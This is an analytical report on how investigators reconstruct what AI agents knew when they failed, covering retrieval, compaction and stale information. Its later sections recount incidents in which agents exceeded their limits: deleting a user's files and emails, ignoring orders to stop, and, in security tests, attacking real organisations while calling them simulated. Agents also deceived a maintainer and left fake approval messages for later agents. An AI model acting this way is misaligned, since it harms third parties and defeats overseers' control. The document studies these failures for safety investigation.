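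The last row alone shows what the model received, and the other rows show why. Suppose the shop's new refund policy came sixth in the search results and the harness kept only the first five. The final input would not include the policy, and an investigator without the ranked list could not tell whether the document had ranked too low or was missing.

Saving only the names of the retrieved documents is risky because somebody may later edit a document without renaming it. If the complete input is missing, an investigator can rebuild it from the saved pieces and the harness code, then compare its length with the model provider's log, which usually records how many tokens each request contained. A mismatch proves that the rebuilt text is wrong. For example, if it has 38,950 tokens and the log shows 41,200, about 2,250 tokens are still missing. The text may still contain errors even if the counts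 match.

### When a fact became true and when the system received it

On 1 March the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 for all requests from that day on. Nobody updates the agent's index until 4 March. On 3 March the customer asks about shoes that arrived 20 days ago. The agent searches the index, finds the 30-day rule and pays the refund.

A standard way to store facts that change in a database is to give every record two time ranges. *Valid time* is the period when the fact is true in the world. *Transaction time* is the period when the database contained that record. An index kept this way would hold three records about refunds.

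| Refund period | True from | True until | In the index from | In the index until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 June | No end date | 1 June | 4 March |
| 30 days | 1 June | 1 March | 4 March | Still there |
| 14 days | 1 March | No end date | 4 March | Still there |

The update on 4 March did not erase the first record. It closed that record and added two new ones, so the index still shows what it contained before the correction. Let $W(v)$ be the rule actually in force on day $v$, and let $I(v,s)$ be the rule for day $v$ according to the index as it stood on day $s$. Then

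$$W(\text{3 March}) = 14, \qquad I(\text{3 March},\ \text{3 March}) = 30, \qquad I(\text{3 March},\ \text{10 March}) = 14$$

The second value describes the agent's situation. An investigator who searches the index on 10 March gets the third value instead, and may conclude that the agent ignored a rule it had been given. An ordinary index overwrites old text, so nobody can look up the second value afterwards unless the harness saved the passages it retrieved.

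An agent's records need one more date than a database's, the date the agent read each item, because the agent works from its own copy. If it read the rule on 3 March and is still working from the same context on 5 March, after the rule has changed, its copy is out of date even though the index is correct.

| When the agent acts | Rule in force | Rule in the index | Rule in the context | If the agent pays the refund |
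|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Correct |
| 3 March | 14 days | 30 days | 30 days | The index was out of date |
| 5 March, rule read on 3 March | 14 days | 14 days | 30 days | The context was out of date, and a new search would have shown it |
| 5 March, rule read that day | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | The agent did not use the rule, or disregarded it |

In the second row, searching the index again would not have helped because it still held the old rule, so the shop needs to update the index faster. In the third row, either a faster update or a new search before paying would have prevented the mistake. Even in the second row, the agent may have been able to get the new rule elsewhere, for example if the shop had already put it on its website and the agent could open web pages.

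An agent can also retrieve information before it applies. If the shop had added the new policy to the index on 20 February, an agent that found it on 25 February and overlooked the start date would have refused a refund the customer was still entitled to.

### When retrieval returns too little

Once investigators have rebuilt the agent's input, they can search it for the fact the agent needed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists types of agent failure for a tool that diagnoses transcripts automatically. Three of them correspond to possible results of this search. In *insufficient context*, the input lacks essential information. In *wrong context*, the agent relies on irrelevant, invalid or misleading text. In a *context miss*, the agent overlooks relevant information in its history.

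In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how language models behave when the needed information is missing. They call a context *sufficient* for a question if the information in it allows a plausible answer, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In a summary of the work, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is supposedly named after. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one on the usual causes of 404 errors is insufficient even though it is on the right subject.

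Retrieved text can be sufficient to answer a question and still be false, so an investigator has to test sufficiency and truth separately. The 30-day rule that the refund agent found on 3 March was sufficient for the customer's question, but it was wrong. Dates matter when the index contains both the old rule and the new one because, under the definition, two conflicting answers are sufficient only if the context also contains a way to choose between them. If the harness drops the starting date when it cuts the policy into passages, the agent has two refund periods and no grounds for preferring either.

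In their most careful test, Joren and colleagues labelled by hand whether the context supplied with each of 115 difficult questions was sufficient to answer it. The context was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. They then recorded whether each of five models answered correctly, declined to answer or gave a wrong answer.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong |
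|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

These models date from 2024 and the samples are small, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The pattern is still useful to an investigator who wants to know whether missing information caused a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 21 wrong answers, 19 of them with insufficient context. GPT-4o gave 16, half of them with sufficient context. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that retrieval failed, and the investigator has to read the context to find out.

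Irrelevant documents may also make a model more willing to answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions incorrectly when it had no documents and 66.1 percent when it had insufficient ones. They suggest that additional context increases the model's confidence. The first figure covers all the questions, but the second covers only those for which the documents were insufficient. If those questions were harder, the comparison exaggerates the effect.

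Insufficient context was common even in well-known test sets. Joren and colleagues labeled these larger sets using a model that had agreed with 93 percent of the human labels. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4 percent of the contexts were insufficient, even though the set comes with its own supporting passages. Truncation explained only a little of this, since raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens helped modestly and raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

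A single search often fails because the agent cannot yet know what to search for. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a request for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents may contain only the server's ID, which the agent then has to use to search another database for the specifications. If the transcript contains the ID but no second search, the agent could have obtained the specifications but did not look for them. If the agent searched again and found nothing, the fault lies in the index or in the agent's access to it.

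### When the right document makes no difference

An agent can have the correct document in its context and still act on other information, such as what the model learned in training. Rashtchian and Juan mention a test question about how many food allergens American labels must list. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023, so a model that learned mainly from older text may have learned eight. If its context contains a table of nine allergens and it answers "eight", it probably relied on its training instead of the document.

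Suppose the agent has the 14-day refund rule in its context on 5 March but tells the customer she has 30 days. The investigator should first search the whole input for "30 days". If the phrase appears in an old memory note or an earlier chat message, the agent may have relied on that passage instead. If it appears nowhere, the figure probably came from training, since 30 days is a common refund period. The investigator can then ask the same model the question without any documents. If it usually answers "30 days", that supports the training explanation but doesn't prove it.

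An agent that states the correct rule may not have read it in the document it retrieved. Joren and colleagues found that, on the larger test sets, leading models answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time even when the context lacked enough information to answer the question. Some of those answers came from training, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the documents supplied one missing fact and the model added the rest. An agent that has not read the rule may get it wrong after the rule next changes.

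In most of the questions, the documents did not contradict anything the model had learned, so these results do not measure direct conflict. Joren and colleagues describe earlier experiments that created conflicts deliberately, for instance by replacing a name in a document with a false one. An investigator can likewise change a document and check whether the agent's answer changes to match.

A model may also fail to use what it has for reasons other than training. With sufficient context, the five models in the table still answered 3 to 25 percent of the questions incorrectly. Joren and colleagues found that some of these models had failed to combine facts correctly or to do the arithmetic. In other cases the document contradicted the answer key, so the model may have read the document correctly. Often the researchers could not determine the cause.

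Joren and colleagues used contexts of at most 6,000 tokens in their main experiments, while the OpenAI transcripts described earlier ran to millions. They cite several studies of the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. Bi and colleagues also describe models as sensitive to position and prone to losing early context, which is why their tool breaks a transcript into structured steps before analysing it. An investigator should therefore record where the relevant passage stood in the input and how much text surrounded it. A warning in the middle of 200,000 tokens of log output is less likely to affect the model's behaviour than one in the last message. Only a rerun with the passage removed or moved can show whether it had any effect.

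### When the world changes between the check and the action

An agent can also check the right fact, understand it correctly and still act on a false belief if the fact changes before it acts. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order at 10:15:02 and finds that nobody has refunded it. At 10:15:03 a human colleague issues the refund. At 10:15:04 the agent issues it again. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

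Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how often agents' tasks leave room for information to change between when an agent reads it and when it relies on it. They started with 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software, then removed those that tested another kind of attack or needed only one tool call, which left 66. In 56 of these, they found that the correct sequence of tool calls included one that read something and a later one that relied on it staying the same.

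This is a measure of exposure. It doesn't show how often anything changes at the wrong moment. For changes that happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$, the probability of at least one during a gap of length $g$ is

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda g}$$

In Lilienthal and Hong's test, the average gap between the two calls was 1.70 seconds. If a record changes once an hour on average, the chance that it changes during that gap is about 1 in 2,100, but the chance rises to 28 percent if the agent waits 20 minutes for somebody to approve the action. An approval step meant to make an agent safer can therefore leave it acting on older information, unless it checks again after the approval. These estimates do not apply to an attacker, who can choose when to change the record.

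Lilienthal and Hong also joined pairs of tool calls into one, so that the model no longer had to process the first result before making the second call. That cut the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Together, this change, automatic rewriting of the user's request, and monitoring for risky pairs of calls reduced the share of runs containing the vulnerability from 12 to 8 percent. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which is weak evidence that the changes helped. A more complete remedy is to have the database enforce the condition, for example by accepting the refund only if the order is still unrefunded at that instant.

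The monitoring classified pairs of calls using only the tools' descriptions, and it detected only 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14 percent in the agent's own plans. The human labellers had also considered the user's request and the agent's plan, and an investigator should do the same.

Such a change is clear from the logs if they are precise enough. The transcript contains a correct reading followed by an action based on it, and the other system's log shows a change in between. But when the gap is only a second or two, a five-second clock error can make the change appear to have happened before the check. A version number that increases every time the record changes avoids this problem. If the agent read version 12 and its refund applied to version 13, the record changed in between.

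The problem also affects agents that operate a web browser, because a page can change after the agent has planned its next click. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes follow-up work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents.

### A failed command taken as successful

In July 2025, Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed a user's files because it acted as if a change had happened when it had not. The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, was trying out the agent. AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reproduces a news report based on the analysis he published on 25 July.

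Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. Its command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed and moved the files one by one.

On Windows, a command to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist gives the file the folder's name instead. Each file after the first overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

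Windows reports "1 file(s) moved" whether it has moved a file into a folder or renamed it. If the model received these messages, they were true and looked like confirmation, but like the valve indicator that Leveson describes, they could not confirm what had happened.

Gupta's main criticism is that the agent never made a *read-after-write* check, which means looking at the result of a change before relying on it. Listing the new folder's contents would have revealed that the folder did not exist. If the agent could run this check, it failed to seek information that it could have obtained. However, the agent later wrote that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, so a listing might also have failed if the new folder was supposed to be outside it. The investigator would have to establish this from the paths in the commands and the harness's permissions.

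The more important record is the result the harness passed to the model after the first command. A command normally returns an error code, with zero for success. If the model received an error and went ahead, it had the correct information but didn't use it. If the harness passed on an empty result, the model had no sign of a failure, and the harness is what needs fixing. Gupta filed a bug report on GitHub, according to the news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, but only a log of the text passed to the model could show which of these happened.

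Harnesses sometimes hide such information. In a discussion of Gupta's post, copied on frontpage, a user of several coding tools reports that the model sometimes did not learn that a command had failed, received output cut too short to be useful, or never received a file the user had attached. This is one person's experience, but Ezell and colleagues list the same kind of problem and give the example of an agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages.

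The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for the log. When Gupta could not find his files, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the files were now in "an unknown location". Its guess about the command fits Gupta's analysis, but most of the files no longer existed. The agent was working backwards from the same transcript and had no record of what had happened on the disk.

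### An instruction lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting messages. Yue wrote in her first post that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* quotes the post in full.

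Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". If she is right, the test could not have revealed the problem, since a small inbox never fills the context.

Several news reports give this explanation as fact. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, for example, reports that the summary omitted her instruction. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) shows that the explanation comes from Yue herself, so the reports do not confirm it independently. The direct evidence would be the summary and the full context before and after it. If the instruction is in the earlier context and missing from the later one, compaction removed it. If the later context still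 contains it, the agent had the instruction and did not follow it, so compaction does not explain the deletions.

The summary can also distort an instruction without removing it. "Suggest what to delete, and wait for approval" might become "The user wants help deleting old email". An investigator who searches only for mentions of deletion would find one and might conclude that the instruction had survived. Searching for the instruction's condition, in this case the need for approval, would show that it was lost.

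Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely. Suppose each summary keeps a particular instruction 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and a long task requires ten summaries. The instruction then survives to the end with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A harness can avoid this by storing standing instructions separately and adding them in full to every input, as it does with the system prompt. The investigator should therefore find out where the user's instruction was stored. A chat message and a line in a permanent instructions file may seem equally authoritative to the user, but compaction may affect only the chat message.

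Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's entry describes an attempt to delete them. The mail server's log could settle which account is correct.

Compaction does not easily explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Willison describes screenshots in which she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, tells it "Do not do that" at 6:01, and sends two more orders to stop in the next two minutes, while it continues to run commands. These messages were new, so a summary of older text should not have removed them. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current run, in which case the model never received them. Or the model may have received them and kept running commands. The inputs to the steps after 6:01 would show which happened,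 and therefore whether the agent knew that Yue wanted it to stop.

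## When the instructions misdescribe the environment

An agent's instructions can also reach the model complete and in the right place but misdescribe its environment. In four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests, the prompts contained the false statement that the models had no internet access.

A false sentence in a prompt is harder to correct than a false altimeter reading. A navigation filter has a variance for each sensor, but a prompt has no such number. Developers train language models to rely on what their operators tell them, which usually works well because operators know things about the task that the model cannot check. The false sentence is also in the context from the start, so it can affect how the model interprets every later result.

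A false instruction is more like Schiaparelli's attitude error, which turned correct radar distances into a false altitude, than like a faulty altimeter. Suppose an agent has been told "You do not have internet access" and then reaches a real web server. It infers that the server is not on the internet and must be part of the exercise. The agent has observed correctly and reasoned validly, but its conclusion is false because the instruction was false. When it reaches more real servers, it concludes that the exercise is larger than it first thought.

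Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. A configuration error can make such a claim false, which gives the agent a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

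### Four security exercises with an open connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers all four incidents. Each took place in a *capture-the-flag exercise*, a security test in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic searched its transcripts in July.

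The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack or where it could look for the flag. If they had listed the permitted targets, the false sentence would have mattered much less, because the model could have checked each computer against the list. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated the scope.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 | Early Opus 4.6 |
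|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Hack a fictional company; no internet access | Attack targets behind a gateway; no internet access | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application; no internet access | Retrieve the flag from a target machine; no internet access |
| Real state | Credentials in the exercise gave access to the internet | The exercise's target machines had internet access | The model could reach a real company with nearly the same name | The model could reach outside computers |
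| Evidence of reality | Working public websites, sign-up checks, outside computers installing its software | Genuine security certificates, later a real company's name | A live website with hundreds of users | Computers that did not fit the exercise |
| What the model wrote | The internet is simulated | The internet is a sealed copy; later, this company is real | The company is real and part of the exercise | The computers belong to the exercise |
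| What it did | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | Broke into an outside system, then stopped | Took user data and deleted an account | Tried to abort, then broke into an outside system |

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge them. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

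#### Mythos 5

The company in Mythos 5's exercise really was simulated, but about 30 actions into the run, the model used credentials it had found there and reached the real internet. A document in the exercise indicated that one of the company's users regularly installed software from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model decided to publish a malicious package there.

Anthropic is unsure whether this was the intended solution. If it was, a properly closed exercise would have needed an imitation of PyPI, so the model had some reason to expect one.

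At action 81, the model ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July report, two of its reasons were that the systems' clocks showed the year 2026 and that it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine.

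The model spent most of the run trying to open an account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to get money to pay for one. Meanwhile, it speculated that the simulation might include text-message services and a payment processor with a button for pretend payments. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

The model published the package more than 1,300 actions after reaching the internet. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. In its reasoning, the model described the scanners as a realistic part of the simulation.

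#### The internal research model

The evaluation environment automatically shut down its target after 24 hours, before the research model had found the flag. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the public internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real.

The model found a certificate authority that exactly matched the genuine one, but a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies arrived faster than the model thought possible. It concluded from this mixed evidence that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet.

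The model then scanned the network around its old target and mistook the computers there, which belonged to unrelated organisations, for other competitors' targets. It tried to enter several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. More than 400 actions later, it recognised a real company's name, wrote that the company was out of scope and stopped attacking it. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from that point.

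#### Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the exercise's fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It wrote that the website and its 433 users were real. It still downloaded their records, read chat histories and deleted an account, and stopped only when the site no longer responded. Three other runs of the exercise attacked the same company less aggressively.

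The model, which correctly believed that the company was real, mistakenly thought it had permission to attack. It assumed that the company was in scope because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The phrase "no internet access" also supports this mistake, because if a player cannot reach anything outside the exercise, the organisers must have arranged for any real website it can reach to be there.

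The relevant knowledge gap concerned whether the attack was authorised. The model assumed it was and almost never questioned this during the attack, although it had found no statement from the company or the organisers to support the assumption. An investigator who asked only whether the model knew the company was real would find no knowledge gap.

#### The early Opus 4.6

The earliest of the four incidents took place in January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model recognised that it could no longer solve the exercise and tried to end the run with a command, but the command did not work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried seven more times during the run.

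It also explored its surroundings and found the same route to the internet as the research model. It broke into an outside party's computer, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

This model never described its surroundings as simulated. It usually wrote that the computers belonged to the exercise, and only once suggested that they might be unrelated to it. If the first abort command had worked, the run would have ended before the attack, even with the same false prompt. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others and considers it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

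Two of the four tasks had become impossible by the time the model attacked an outside system, and in a third the model had been failing for about 1,800 actions. A capture-the-flag prompt implies that the player can find the flag. If that is no longer true, an agent that keeps trying has to look further and further from its original target. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that a challenge is solvable. But that check would not have prevented the research model's problem, because its target was still running at the start.

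### Why a real environment can look staged

Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation. A language model learns mostly from text written before its training ended, and people then use it for months or years. If it assumes that the present is the last period it read much about, correct dates will seem wrong to it. In a later Anthropic test, a model noted that its environment gave the date as August 2026. It reasoned that the real year was 2025, so a real website's certificates would have been dated 2025.

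The date is weak evidence of whether a server is real or simulated. A real server shows today's date, and so does a simulated one if it takes the time from the computer it runs on. In both cases, a model should expect a date after the end of its training. Certificate authorities, companies and software versions can also look unfamiliar because they appeared after training.

Realistic details are also weak evidence that a system is real. Designers make security exercises realistic because they want to know what a model could do to a real organisation, so a convincing login page could belong to an exercise or a real system. Better evidence would be something the designers could hardly have provided, such as current information from many unrelated organisations.

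The models have also spent much of their training in simulations. Anthropic suggests that this may bias them towards assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain. It found examples in Mythos 5's *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. In about 0.025 percent of these training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive actions as acceptable. In one episode, it decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, without clear permission, because the environment was "a sandbox anyway".

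That environment really was a sandbox, so nobody lost any money. A model that learns to act this way will look harmless until it wrongly believes it is in a simulation. But Anthropic did not find that training consistently encouraged this behavior. In the group of computer-use tasks where it was most common, the rate fell from 0.65 percent early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14 percent late in training. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

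### How a strong starting belief absorbs contrary evidence

A model that trusts its prompt should not abandon it at the first odd detail. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that it is on the real internet, which means odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that each realistic detail it notices is twice as likely on the real internet as in a good exercise. By Bayes' rule, the odds after $n$ independent details are

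$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{exercise})} = \frac{1}{999} \times 2^n$$

After five details, the probability that the internet is real is 3 percent, so the model can reasonably remain confident that it is in an exercise. After ten it is 51 percent, and after twenty it is 99.9 percent. But if the model explains each detail by saying that the exercise is very realistic, it treats the detail as equally likely whether or not the internet is real, and the probability stays at 1 in 1,000 however much evidence arrives.

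This calculation treats "exercise" as a single explanation, which hides another mistake. The prompt made an ordinary exercise with a few computers likely, but it gave much less support to a working copy of the whole internet, with its own email providers and payment companies. Suppose the model now finds that hundreds of public websites work as they should.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of seeing this | Probability after |
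|---|---|---|---|
| Small closed exercise | 99.899% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Closed copy of the whole internet | 0.001% | Almost certain | 1.0% |
| Real internet, open by mistake | 0.1% | Almost certain | 98.9% |

The observation nearly rules out the small exercise. A model that remains confident it is in an exercise is now treating a copy of the internet as being as likely as the small exercise seemed before, even though such a copy was never that likely.

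The starting figures are invented, and a model trained on many imitation websites might reasonably give the copy a higher starting probability. If the copy starts at 1 percent, the real internet ends up at only about 9 percent. The model would then probably be right that it is in a simulation, but 9 percent is still far too high to justify an attack. If harming a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad as solving the exercise is good, the attack is worthwhile only if the probability that the target is real is below about 1 in 1,000.

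A model is no longer justified in trusting its original explanation once that explanation has failed and the model has to keep adding assumptions to save it. Mythos 5 had probably reached this point while looking for a phone number, hundreds of actions before it published the package. By then its theory required text-message services and payment processors to be simulated, and it had not tested whether any of them were. The evidence was not especially hard to interpret, since separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool results one at a time, judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system.

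The research model had better grounds for doubt because some of its evidence pointed towards a simulation, but the missing folder and the fast replies could have had ordinary explanations, such as a deletion or a nearby server. Anthropic's first report called the models' belief in a simulation arguably reasonable, but its later assessment described both Mythos 5's and the research model's reasoning as biased.

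### The UK institute's deliberate internet access

In a similar case at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), staff deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of security exercises with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

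In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, the agent appeared to mistake an unrelated project for part of its task. It submitted malicious code to the project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code.

Some of AISI's prompts had a different fault. They misled the agent into believing it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the exercise. This may have encouraged it to look elsewhere, but AISI reports that agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had all the necessary instructions. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.

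The agents also gave one another false information. According to the technical report, one left a fake automated message for the next agent, claiming that the malicious change had been approved. Later agents found and used accounts and files that earlier ones had left. The runs were not independent, so nine out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way on its own.

The AISI case shows that agents can attack real people without being given false information about internet access. The false claim may still have mattered in the four Claude incidents, because the exercises and prompts differed in other ways too. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also distinguishes Anthropic's accidental connection from AISI's deliberate one, but he considers the lack of monitoring to be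 the failure they had in common.

AISI could not establish in its August report when the agent understood that its actions were real. Researchers at the institute later ran simulated versions of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its human targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

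### How models handle false premises in tests

The most direct way to measure the effect of the false sentence would be to run the same exercise with three prompts: one that falsely denies internet access, one that correctly states that it is available, and one that tells the model not to use it. Anthropic's September assessment does not report such a comparison. Its closest tests use a different false premise, that the model can complete the task within the rules.

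In one of these tests, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5's reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the environment was a simulation.

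The models were right that they were being tested, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that recognises a test and breaks the rules might behave better on a real network, or it might mistake the real network for another test. An automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

The same problem appears outside security work. Anthropic gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their closed environment. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

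Anthropic also ran 12 scenarios five times each to measure how much models distort their reasoning to suit the task. A model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most models from the Claude 4 series of 2025 up to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Opus 4.6 was among the worst on this measure, yet it took severely harmful actions in only 21 percent of the capture-the-flag runs. The two tests used different scenarios, but the results suggest that a tendency to explain away evidence does not by itself determine how harmful a model's actions will be.

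Training can reduce the tendency. Anthropic makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. An experimental version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on the ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

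## Inferring belief from reasoning text and follow-up questions

In its first report on the Claude incidents, in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. Its evidence was the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it acts or answers. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

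A model's own statements are still useful evidence of what it believed. Anthropic trusts them more than its readings of activations or its reruns of edited transcripts, because researchers have the most experience interpreting such statements. An investigator can read the model's reasoning from the run, question the model partway through the stored transcript, or show a new copy of the model each piece of evidence separately.

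### Reading the reasoning step by step

The investigator first chooses a question about the real state, such as "Is this server on the public internet?" For every step of the run, they note what information the model had just received, what it wrote about the question, and what it did next. Steps where the model wrote nothing about the question need their own category, because otherwise it will look as if the model still believed its last statement.

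Anthropic labelled the reasoning of Mythos 5 and its internal research model in this way.

| How the reasoning treated new evidence | Mythos 5, during the incident | Research model, while testing whether the internet was real |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a real system | 1% | 31% |
| Part of a simulation | 72% | 38% |
| Ambiguous | No separate figure | 24% |
| No position | 27% | 7% |

The columns cover different kinds of activity, since Mythos 5 hardly debated the question. Its 1 percent consists of three passages. Anthropic calls this a share of all actions, but three of the run's about 1,880 actions would be 0.16 percent. The percentages probably refer to a smaller set of steps that the assessment does not define.

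Some passages don't fit any label. Five times, Mythos 5 responded to signs of a real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. If an action doesn't depend on whether the internet is real, the model's belief about that cannot explain the action. However, none of the five passages came while the model was considering a harmful step, so they don't show that it was equally indifferent when it published the malicious package.

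Language models did most of the labelling, and Anthropic's staff could not check all of it. So Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single percentages, because a grader that is too quick to label passages "simulated" will usually do so in both conditions.

### Pausing the run to ask a question

An investigator can question a model about a past run by cutting the transcript at a chosen step, adding a question from a person and sampling the model's reply. The model then has the same context it had at that step, plus the question. Its reply shows what it would have said if somebody had interrupted it there to ask.

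Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility changed greatly during the run, though the measured shares are approximate.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world effects |
|---|---|
| Shortly after deciding to publish the package, around action 70 | 88% |
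| Until action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| From there to the first compaction, around action 870 | 5–25% |
| Between the two compactions, including publication of the package | Near 0% |
| Just after the second compaction, around action 1,690 | 40% |
| The rest of the run | 30% |

New evidence does not easily explain the steep fall between actions 170 and 250, when the model was trying one real email provider after another.

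Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. This is a weaker claim than saying the model believed the internet was real, because the model usually hedged its admissions with phrases such as "10% chance".

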